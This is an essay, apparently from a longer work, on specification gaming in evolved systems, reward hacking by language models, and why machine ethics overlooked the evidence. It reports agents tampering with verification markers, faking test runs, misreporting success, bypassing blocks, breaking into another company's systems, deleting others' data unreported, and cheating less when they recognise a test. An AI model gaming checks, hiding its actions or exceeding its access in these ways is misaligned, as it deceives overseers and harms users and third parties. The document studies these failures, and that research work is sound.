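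The collection can't show how often exploits happen. The organisers asked for surprises, so researchers didn't submit runs that had gone as planned, and the organisers then picked the best stories. Even if all 90 submissions had described exploits, the rate would be one in ten if they came from 900 experiments and one in ten thousand if they came from 900,000. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the number and variety of the stories that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, and their long experience is some evidence for it, but the stories alone don't establish it. The survey they suggest, asking researchers how often evolution surprises them, would be a first step towards an estimate.

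The collection is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out exploits that nobody noticed. Researchers caught several of these exploits because the results were too good. Krcah's creatures improved nearly tenfold, Feldt's controllers were almost perfect at once, and GenProg's variants suddenly all got full marks. An exploit that raised a score by 5% would look like ordinary progress, and a researcher who never watched the winning solution run might publish it as a success.

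In program repair, researchers can count false successes, because a formal specification can sometimes settle whether a program is correct. Researchers gave faulty programs from a standard benchmark to GenProg and three other repair tools, then checked the patches against formal specifications. The tools were significantly more likely to accept a false repair than to produce a real one. These figures apply only to the programs and tests used, and they don't measure the rate of exploitation, because a false repair can be a near miss that the tests failed to catch. But the researchers started with a fixed set of tasks and recorded the outcome of each, which the 2018 collection did not attempt.

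### Krakovna's list and DeepMind's article

In April 2018, a month after the preprint appeared, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna published a list of about 30 examples of specification gaming. She had merged several existing lists, including the one by Lehman and colleagues, and invited the public to submit more through an online form. Unlike the collection, her list covers reinforcement learning as well as evolution, and it leaves out solutions that are merely surprising. A reader who sees a single exploit tends to think of an obvious way to prevent it, but this is harder to keep doing after dozens of examples, each with a different obvious remedy that its designer missed. Like the collection, the list is weak evidence of how often specification gaming happens, because people submit the cases they notice and enjoy.

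By April 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published their article on specification gaming, the list had grown to around 60 examples. They explained why the examples matter even to people with no interest in simulators. A deployed system has no simulator bugs to exploit, but its designers still make assumptions about the world it runs in. Engineers building a traffic management system might assume, without thinking about it, that the software controlling the roads has no security holes. A capable enough system could find such a hole and use it.

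Krakovna and colleagues also discuss reward tampering, which includes wireheading. Their examples are hypothetical, such as a traffic system that nudges people towards destinations that are easy to reach. GenProg's deletion of the answer files was a small real case, and it required only a program that could write to the disk that stored the answers.

Human judgement could replace the written score, since people can often recognise a good result that they could not define. A human judge would have rejected the piles of rock and the 20-metre lens. But human judgement failed when a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp an object and a person judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so it looked to the person as if it had grasped the object.

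## Language models that game their tests, and machine ethics since 2018

The researchers in the 2018 collection mostly relied on random mutation, and most random changes to a program break it. By 2025 several laboratories were running evolutionary algorithms in which a language model writes the changes. The system gives the model the code and score of a promising candidate and prompts it for a better version. It then scores the new version, keeps it if the score is high, and repeats the process.

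Selection works as before, but the variation is much better informed. A language model trained on a lot of code can write a single edit that combines several changes that work only together. This helps it find exploits as well as the real improvements engineers use it for.

### Evolutionary search driven by language models

Google DeepMind announced the best-known of these systems, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method known since 1969 requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. The user has to supply a program that scores every candidate automatically.

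Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and occasionally saw what they called a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited a leaky scoring program and left the problem unsolved. One source of leaks was a condition that had to hold everywhere but that the program tested only at separate points. Suppose that a function on the interval from 0 to 1 must never be negative, and that the program checks it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function

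*f*(*x*) = −sin²(1000π*x*)

is exactly 0 at every one of those points and falls to −1 halfway between them. It passes the check, although it is negative almost everywhere. Checking ten times as many points doesn't help, because a function that oscillates ten times as fast would pass again. A sounder check also limits how steep the function can be. If its slope never exceeds *L* and the points are *h* apart, the function can't fall more than *Lh*/2 below its value at the nearest point, so any function that is at least *Lh*/2 at every point is safe.

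In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved low-level programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. The system checked that each program gave the same answer as a trusted reference program and then timed it. Sakana reported programs that ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outsiders who ran the published code found that one program with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than the standard version.

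Sakana then explained that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. The reference program left its correct answer in memory, and a new program could receive the same memory for its own output. A program that did hardly any work could therefore pass, because the checker was comparing the reference answer with itself. Researchers had caught GenProg's broken programs because the programs all suddenly got perfect scores. Sakana's results were also implausibly good, but the company published them as a success before anyone there found the fault.

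The Darwin Gödel Machine is the closest of the three to Eurisko, because it modifies itself. Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their co-author Jeff Clune helped to organise the 2018 collection. Each candidate is a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run tests. The agent rewrites its own code to produce a descendant. The system keeps an archive of working agents and picks parents from it, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software faults, had risen from 20% to 50%, although the language model had stayed the same.

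In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to breed out the agents' tendency to claim they had run tests when they had not, and to write fake output to match. The researchers had the software add markers to the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so that a checking function could identify the fakes. One descendant was instructed not to remove the markers but did so anyway, which left the function unable to recognise fakes and gave the descendant a perfect score. Lenat had put part of Eurisko's code beyond the reach of its rules in the early 1980s to prevent this kind of tampering. The researchers noticed the exploit because they had kept a record of every change along each line of descent. Users of evolutionary search who have read the 2018 collection have good reason to keep such a record too.

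### Reward hacking in trained models

Developers train most leading language models partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as passing a set of software tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task. It also found that the models could tell that users would not want this, and that they disavowed cheating when asked. Unlike Sims's falling creatures, which had no representation of walking, a language model can describe the intended solution correctly and still take the shortcut, so explaining the task more clearly may not be enough.

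Some of the evidence comes from the text models write while working towards an answer. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a passage, written by an OpenAI model during training, that sets out a plan to return success whenever the input is empty and ends with "Let's hack." It also reports that when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get round the block.

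Researchers now plant opportunities to cheat and count how often models take them, which gives a rate that the 2018 collection could not provide. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. Of the three detection methods it compared, extra tests hidden from the agents improved detection only slightly, while a language model that judged the work was highly effective in unambiguous cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) built the loopholes into the tasks so that a program could detect their use without relying on a judge.

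The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents longer tasks in which they can skip a verification step, infer an answer from stray information or tamper with the evaluation. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 family. Of two closely related DeepSeek models, the one with more reinforcement learning exploited the same tasks much more often. Comparing these two gives better evidence about the effect of training than comparing models from different companies, which differ in many other ways.

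Cybersecurity tests produced higher figures. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the testing software. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on similar tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

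The most serious known case also came that month. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had imagined that a traffic system might find a security hole its designers had assumed did not exist. In this case the hole was in another company's systems, so the people who set the test could not have patched it themselves.

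Cheating is rarer in ordinary use, as far as anyone can tell. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, an agent that had to convert some tests to a new format deleted a test it could not convert, then reported the conversion as complete. A public collection of complaints, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, holds 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, of which a language model labelled 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. These reports are unverified and cannot be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well.

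Benchmark designers have started to follow the 2018 collection's advice to examine a score as an adversary would. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted past incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw and built a system that uses coding agents to search other people's benchmarks for these flaws. Weimer's check for whether an empty program could pass a test was a simple precursor of this method.

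### Why training spreads these habits

An ordinary test can't easily show whether a model is trying to help its user or please its grader, because both aims usually lead to the same behavior. To separate them, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

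All the versions came from one run, so the difference between them probably reflects the training. This doesn't show that released models, which do get safety training, have the same tendency. It's also unclear how well a belief that researchers instil for an experiment represents what a model has learned about its real graders.

Van der Weij and colleagues (December 2026) offer a mathematical account of why traits spread during such training in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The resemblance to selection is clear even in a much simplified model. Suppose that a model shows behaviour *i* with probability *pᵢ* and that this behaviour earns a reward *rᵢ*. A common kind of update changes the probability to

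*pᵢ*′ = *pᵢe*^(η*rᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* *pⱼe*^(η*rⱼ*)

where η sets the size of the step. The odds of behaviour *a* against behaviour *b* are therefore multiplied by *e*^(η(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)) at every update. The odds of the scan-only parcel robots grew in the same way, by a factor of 1.5 in each generation, and what the designer wanted appears in neither formula.

The framework's main prediction is that if the amount of computing stays fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates. Each update multiplies the odds of a trick that works only in the current environment, relative to honest behaviour, by *e*^0.02. It multiplies the odds of a general habit of working out what the grader rewards by *e*^0.01, whatever the environment. If the whole run takes place in one environment, the trick gains more. If the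 run is split evenly across ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick's odds grow about sevenfold over its 100 updates, while the general habit's odds grow about 22,000-fold over all 1,000.

Jakobi's remedy of varying the simulator from trial to trial only partly works for language models. It discourages narrow tricks, but every trial has a grader, so a strategy aimed at the grader still works however much the trials vary.

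Training also differs from evolution in how an exploit can affect other behaviour. In an evolving population, each candidate has its own genome, and an exploit spreads as its carriers displace the rest. A creature that evolved to fall over in Sims's simulator could not develop worse behaviour as a result. Training adjusts a single network, so rewarding a shortcut in one task can change how the model behaves in unrelated ones. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

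### Whether the newest models cheat less

At the start of December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, as Faisal explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). The seven models with the lowest scores are all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

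| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Weld and Etzioni had imagined almost exactly this failure in 1994 for their file-deleting softbot.

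The best models cheated in about one run in a hundred and the worst in more than half, which suggests that developers can reduce cheating a great deal. Being new does not by itself account for the low rates, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen and GPT-6.2 Astra have report dates only five days apart. An average over scenarios can also hide a fault concentrated in one of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models.

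Low scores are also harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Ofria's organisms also behaved differently when tested, though they did not recognise the test. In November 2026 a researcher who writes as peralice reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* the effect of adding one sentence telling the model that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. In an environment designed to tempt models into cheating, the sentence reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. On the researcher's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gave the two models the same score.

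The work took only a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. Fable 5.2's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first thought the graders had flagged honest work by mistake. But the model had misstated the numbers in its code in ways that changed what its solutions did. It also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

Anthropic measures this awareness by examining a model's internal activity. It reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company hardly estimated how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how much to adjust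 a low rate of cheating.

Another objection is that some of this behaviour isn't cheating, because the instructions were ambiguous. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra played chess against a strong program. The prompt told the model that this was an evaluation of its "ability to play chess", and only a win scored. The computer also had Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Astra used Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never mentioned it in its final report.

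Hoang pointed out that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count the available tools as part of its ability. When the prompt linked to a definition that limited ability to the model's own thinking, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five games and lost them all. Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings and retested the five most promising in ten new games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Hoang concluded that researchers should distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from deliberately breaking a known one.

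This weakens the claim that Astra knowingly broke a rule. Brendan Long replied in a comment on the post that an experimenter can try many phrasings and see which works, whereas someone who relies on the system has to know in advance that it will do what they meant. Long is right about safety, and his reply fits the usual meaning of specification gaming, which doesn't require a broken rule. For example, no rule prohibited Sims's creatures from falling over. Whether Astra misbehaved depends on how it could reasonably have read the prompt, but either way the experimenters measured Stockfish's chess ability when they wanted to measure Astra's.

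Ambiguity can't explain all of the cheating, either. A clear definition stopped the engine use in Hoang's few chess games, but explicit bans only reduced cheating in the cybersecurity tests. Kouremetis told some of the cybersecurity agents not to search for the solution, and gave others a list of prohibited behaviour and a warning that cheating meant failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the testing software, much as Krcah's jumping creatures found another loophole after he closed the first.

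### Machine ethics adopts rewards

By the time these tests appeared, machine ethicists had been able to read the 2018 collection for years. The most direct link between the two fields is its first author, Joel Lehman. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, asked how to train an agent when people disagree about which moral theory is right. They gave the agent a degree of belief in each theory and let each theory score its actions. The simplest way to combine the scores is to choose the action *a* with the highest

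Σ*ᵢ* *CᵢWᵢ*(*a*)

where *Cᵢ* is the agent's belief in theory *i* and *Wᵢ*(*a*) is how good action *a* is according to that theory.

Moral theories are difficult to weigh against each other because they have no common unit. Suppose that an agent can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The agent has 60% belief in a utilitarian theory that scores −1 for each death, and 40% belief in a theory that scores −1 for actively killing someone and 0 for standing by. Weighted by belief, diverting the tram scores −1 and standing by scores −3, so the agent diverts it. If the second theory's scale were changed so that the same disapproval of killing scored −10, diverting would score −4.6 and the agent would stand by. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried voting schemes that limit the influence of any one theory, and tested them on small simulations of such tram dilemmas.

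They found that moral uncertainty can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from following a single theory. This offers some protection against specification gaming, because an action that exploits one theory's score may score badly under the others. It doesn't help if the theories rely on the same faulty measurement. If the program that counts the people on the track misses someone, every theory that gives weight to deaths will be applied using the same wrong number. The paper addresses disagreement about morality, the obstacle that Allen and colleagues named in 2006. Lehman's earlier work dealt with a different problem, how a score can fail even when everyone agrees on the goal.

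Other machine ethicists were adopting reinforcement learning too. In their systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics* (2024), Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik explain that earlier surveys of the field mostly left this work out because it had become common only in the last few years. They sort the studies by how each specifies ethical behaviour, which parts of the learning system it uses and where it tests the agent. Choosing rewards had thus become a normal part of machine ethics.

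Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2022) show how careful this work can be in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. Their agent gets an ordinary reward *R*₀ for its task, a penalty *R_N* for breaking a norm and a bonus *R_E* for praiseworthy acts, which they combine as

*R* = *R*₀ + *w*(*R_N* + *R_E*)

They then calculate how large the weight *w* must be for the best policy to be ethical. In their example, an agent finds rubbish in its way and can throw it aside or take it to a bin. Suppose throwing it aside earns 10 points for a quick journey and a penalty of 1, while using the bin earns 7 points and a bonus of 1, with the penalty and bonus each multiplied by *w*. The ethical choice scores higher when 7 + *w* is more than 10 − *w*, so *w* must exceed 1.5.

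The calculation guarantees that the agent's self-interest won't outweigh its ethical rewards, but not that those rewards measure ethical conduct. In a more open setting, if the agent earned the bonus each time it put rubbish in the bin, it could earn it repeatedly by taking the same bag out and putting it back, as Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner did with its dirt. A larger *w* would make this more attractive.

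*How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Lund University, also takes the bottom-up approach. It brings together seven papers, two of which develop a framework based on virtue ethics. In the second of these, Stenseke built simulated agents that learn character traits while sharing limited resources. A "eudaimonic" reward represents the goal of living well. This reward is a fitness function, and an agent that learns from it could in principle increase it without living any better.

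Stenseke argues in the thesis that people who build moral machines should closely study the human practices in which the machines will operate. This is sound advice for anyone who wants to write a better score, because the 2018 collection showed that designers often leave out what experts in a practice take for granted. But the thesis's three "grand challenges" are that morality is multifaceted, contentious and computationally hard. All three concern the difficulty of knowing what is right, which is a separate problem from a robot finding a loophole in its reward.

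*Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (Eiben, Ellers, Meynen and colleagues, 2021) considers physical robots that can reproduce and evolve, with 3D printers making the parts. Agoston Eiben is an evolutionary computation researcher, and his co-authors include the philosopher Sven Nyholm. The paper argues that the randomness and complexity of evolution severely weaken human control. It warns that the robots could multiply too fast, evolve harmful or unsuitable traits, or come to dominate people or other life.

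The work of Eiben and colleagues is a clear exception to the field's neglect of how evolutionary systems behave. They recommend keeping reproduction in a central facility that people can shut down to stop a population from growing. Their second risk, what they call maladaptation, comes closest to specification gaming, and a shutdown helps with it only if somebody notices the fault. Robots that had evolved to look well adapted during inspection would pass through the facility undetected.

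### Gudmunsen's proposal to evolve moral agents

Gudmunsen's 2023 thesis is an especially clear test of whether the 2018 collection reached machine ethics, because it recommends evolving moral agents and discusses the software involved. Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Responsibility requires autonomy, which an agent lacks if its actions come mainly from another agent's choices. Designed machines usually lack autonomy because their behaviour comes from their designers. Evolution is not an agent, so an evolved machine could be autonomous.

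Gudmunsen therefore rejects the goal-directed genetic algorithms that Muntean and Howard proposed and turns to open-ended artificial life. Gudmunsen's main example is Avida, a platform for evolving self-copying programs. In one experiment, Avida organisms evolved to perform a complex logical operation by combining simpler abilities. In another, which Clune, Ofria and colleagues published in 2011, experimenters let organisms help others to their own detriment. Organisms that helped only those with similar genomes did better than organisms that helped everyone.

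Gudmunsen regards these organisms as a promising start, but thinks they still depend too much on their designers. To remedy this, Gudmunsen proposes a much richer world, with changing climates, many ways of living and a simple physics that lets bodies evolve in small steps. The designers should behave like gods who don't intervene. If they generated 10,000 possible worlds, they should pick one at random, because choosing the world most likely to produce brains might undermine the organisms' autonomy.

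Gudmunsen does not discuss exploits in the chapter that sets out this plan, and the thesis's reference list doesn't include the 2018 collection, Krakovna's list or Sims's papers. It includes two works by Ofria on Avida, the paper with Clune, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Gudmunsen thus relied on one of the collection's organisers and one of its contributors for evidence about what artificial evolution can achieve, but not for their warnings about it. The thesis mentions AI alignment in an earlier chapter, as a reason people might not want advanced machines.

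In the thesis, Gudmunsen did notice that designers control a learning system's "measures of success", and objected that this undermines the system's autonomy. Gudmunsen also allowed that moral capacities might evolve "in unexpected or unanticipated ways", but expected that they would still make the organisms more responsive to moral reasons. The evolved exploits give little support to that expectation, because the unexpected behavior often raised the score at the expense of the designers' purpose.

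An open-ended world has no fitness function to game, but organisms could still exploit faults in the simulator. Gudmunsen expects cooperation to evolve because it benefits organisms that face common dangers and scarce resources. If an error in the simulated physics gave free energy to organisms that twitched quickly, as one did in Sims's early work, food would no longer be scarce for them, and one of the pressures towards cooperation would weaken.

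Sims could correct such an error and start again, but Gudmunsen's designers would find this harder to justify. Each time they changed the physics because they disliked how a population had evolved, they would be selecting worlds by their results. Gudmunsen accepts some design at the start, so a single correction might leave the organisms autonomous. After dozens of such corrections, the designers would have much more influence over the result. In the thesis, Gudmunsen does not weigh the need to fix faults against the need to avoid intervening.

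Gudmunsen's last stage, putting the organisms to use, again requires evaluation. A designer would find the part of an organism's program that responds to moral reasons, extract it as a "moral module" and connect it to a second program that translates real situations into the terms of the simulated world. Gudmunsen worries that the translation could introduce human bias. A module that evolved in simple physics could also fail outside it, as robot controllers did because of the reality gap. To find the module, the designer would run large numbers of psychological experiments on the organisms. Someone would have to decide which responses counted as moral, and an organism could give the right responses in the experiments while behaving differently in the rest of its world.

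## Why the evidence stayed outside machine ethics

Unlike Gudmunsen, most machine ethicists cited no evolutionary experiments, and hardly anyone has asked why in print. Six explanations are plausible, but they are inferences. The assessments of them are also inferences, though they rest on documented dates, counts and reference lists.

| Possible explanation | What one would expect if it were right |
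|---|---|
| Researchers passed the stories on by word of mouth | Outsiders start using the cases only after the 2018 collection, and machine ethicists are among them |
| Machine ethicists built rule-followers, to which optimisation seemed irrelevant | Few of their systems optimise or learn, and those that do come with warnings about exploits |
| They asked which morality to install and took the installing for granted | Their texts start from moral dilemmas and worry about disagreement |
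| They read evolution as the origin of morality | The evolutionary work they cite is about cooperation |
| The exploits looked like harmless, funny bugs | People who heard the stories laughed and moved on |
| The fields had separate journals, conferences and training | Few people publish in both fields, and few references cross over |

Writers on AI risk had no training in evolved hardware either, but Bostrom and others cited the evolved circuits from 2014 onwards. A good explanation of why machine ethics did not draw on this evidence should account for the difference.

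### What an outsider could have read

The weakest explanation is that the evidence circulated by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues describe the stories as an oral tradition, which is fair for some of them, such as Feldt's aircraft brake. But Lenat, Sims, Thompson, and Bird and Layzell had all published by 2002, before most of the founding texts of machine ethics. Writers on AI risk cited the evolved circuits two to four years before Lehman and colleagues' collection appeared. In 2023, when anyone could download the collection, Gudmunsen still recommended evolving moral agents without citing it.

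A weaker version of the claim is more convincing, because the published cases were scattered and had no common name. Even Bostrom and MIRI, who had strong reason to look for such evidence, did not make prominent use of the evolved radio until twelve years after Bird and Layzell described it.

### What machine ethicists built

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) give the best count of the field's systems in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*. They searched eight research databases, followed up related work, and kept 49 papers that implemented an ethical machine or described one in enough detail for someone to build it. Logical reasoning was the most common technique. Only about 10% of the papers relied on learning alone. Two of these used reinforcement learning, two used neural networks, and one, by Howard and Muntean, combined neural networks with evolution.

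Machine ethicists were familiar with optimisation, even though these figures fit the idea of a field that relied on rules. The same classification lists optimisation in 16 of its 50 entries (one paper describes two systems). One program, Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, calculates the utility of each available action and picks the one with the highest. But machine ethicists rarely searched a large space of possible solutions. Jeremy compares only a few actions from a list it is given, while Sims's runs tested thousands of creatures that nobody had designed.

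They also did little testing of their systems. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that more than half of the papers offered no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Krcah discovered his somersaulting poles by running the search and watching the winners. Someone who works through a few scenarios on paper is unlikely to find an exploit, so the limited testing may have mattered as much as the choice of technique.

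The survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues probably understates the role of evolution. They excluded purely theoretical papers, and simulations that show how ethics emerges, for example through an evolutionary algorithm "without any validation". That rule would exclude much of the work in Danielson's tradition.

The explanation also implies that warnings about exploits should have appeared once the field turned to learning. Vishwanath and colleagues found that work on reinforcement learning in machine ethics rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023, the last full year they covered. They list 22 papers that build ethics into the reward function. The challenges they set for the field are a shared taxonomy, better benchmarks and closer ties to moral philosophy and psychology. They do not include reward hacking, although they note that a reward function can determine whether an agent performs well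 or badly.

Their review includes a paper on negative side effects and a benchmark that measures trade-offs between reward and ethical behaviour, so the neglect was no longer complete. Still, the habit of building systems that follow rules explains the neglect much better for the first two decades than for the years since 2020.

### Which morality to install

*Why Machine Ethics?*, the 2006 article by Allen and colleagues, opens with the runaway trolley dilemma. In such dilemmas, the reader knows exactly how many people are on each track and the driver can't make the number look smaller, so the only question left is what would be right.

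Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* also starts with ethical theory. It describes machine morality as mostly philosophical reflection with a few experiments, and the first question on its list is whether utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative or Asimov's laws can serve as practical procedures for judging actions. Even in 2024, Vishwanath and colleagues titled part of their discussion "whose ethics?" and urged researchers to state who had decided what counted as right.

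Tolmeijer and colleagues write that there are objective, measurable criteria for a good thermostat, whereas people disagree about what it means for a machine to carry out a task morally. But a heating controller evolved to keep its own thermometer at 20 degrees could heat only the corner where the thermometer hangs and leave the rest of the room cold.

Machine ethicists did pay attention to installation. About half of the papers with a formal evaluation used some kind of proof, and Bringsjord and his colleagues cared greatly about whether a robot would follow its code. But few machine ethicists asked whether the robot's inputs, or the score it was trained on, described the world correctly.

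With that correction, this explanation fits the texts better than any of the others. It also accounts for the contrast with the writers on AI risk. Bostrom and MIRI began by asking what a powerful machine would do with a goal it had been given, and the evolved circuits were evidence about that. But a circuit that had evolved into a radio did not help a reader decide whether Kant or Bentham was right.

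### Evolution as the origin of morality

Machine ethicists who did write about evolution mostly wanted to know where morals come from. Allen and colleagues, for example, drew on research about cooperation in their 2005 article. Wallach grouped evolution with developmental psychology as an inspiration for bottom-up methods, and suggested borrowing from Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied how children's moral judgement develops in stages.

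Natural selection has already produced creatures with moral dispositions, so a writer who starts from human morality is looking at a case where evolution turned out fairly well. Sims had to start with a score and see what evolved. This difference probably made artificial evolution look more dependable to ethicists than to the people who used it.

Wallach also saw an ethical advantage in broad search, because a computer might consider far more options than a person, as it does in chess, and find a better course of action that no person had thought of. That is true if the computer ranks the options correctly, but Feldt's controllers found an unforeseen course of action that would have wrecked the aircraft.

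The reference lists support this explanation, but it applies to few researchers, since most of the field ignored evolution. It is still useful because it accounts for researchers whom the focus on rules does not explain. Even they could have found a warning in Axelrod's evolved strategies.

### Harmless, funny bugs

Lehman and colleagues confirm that practitioners told these stories for laughs, fixed the bugs and carried on. *NERO*, a video game released in 2005, is an example. Players train a squad of robots that evolve as the game runs, and place walls to teach them to go round obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in the game's physics, which the developers fixed.

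Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft-bodied creatures in simulation, with equally comical results. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that their undersides sank into the floor before the next one. The simulator corrected this by pushing them upwards, and the added energy let them vibrate across the ground.

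This is good evidence of how evolutionary researchers treated the exploits, and it may explain why they didn't try to interest anyone else in them. It is little evidence of how machine ethicists reacted, because none is known to have heard the stories and dismissed them. And writers on AI risk took the stories seriously despite their humour.

### Separate journals, conferences and training

Two recent studies measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research have become. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) starts with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It keeps the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. It then links coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

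In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same type, significantly more than expected by chance. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the researchers' labels.

The divide is real, but some of the figures make it look wider than it is. About half of the authors in the network counted as mixed because their papers contained both safety and ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of this concentration does not depend on the division between safety and ethics.

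The study's list of safety keywords includes "specification gaming" and "reward hacking", so an ethics paper that discussed them would no longer count as pure ethics. The study therefore can't show how often ethicists write about these exploits.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences over the same years. The paper is about the neglect of anti-Black racism in safety research, but its counts also show where safety and ethics papers appear. Of 2,182 safety papers, 97.1% appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, and only 63 at the three ethics conferences. Of the ethics papers, 65.8% appeared at the technical conferences. An ethicist who attended only the ethics conferences would have come across about ten safety papers a year, though the large technical conferences had more than a thousand in 2025.

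Neither study tests the explanation directly. Both cover work from 2020 onward, long after machine ethics took shape, and neither includes a conference on evolutionary computation. Both define "ethics" mostly as fairness, privacy and accountability. In Silva's data, normative and philosophical foundations, the category closest to machine ethics, accounts for 313 of 4,226 ethics papers (about 7%). The focus on conference papers also leaves out much of the safety literature, because *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) notes that some communities discuss the subject mainly on online forums such as LessWrong.

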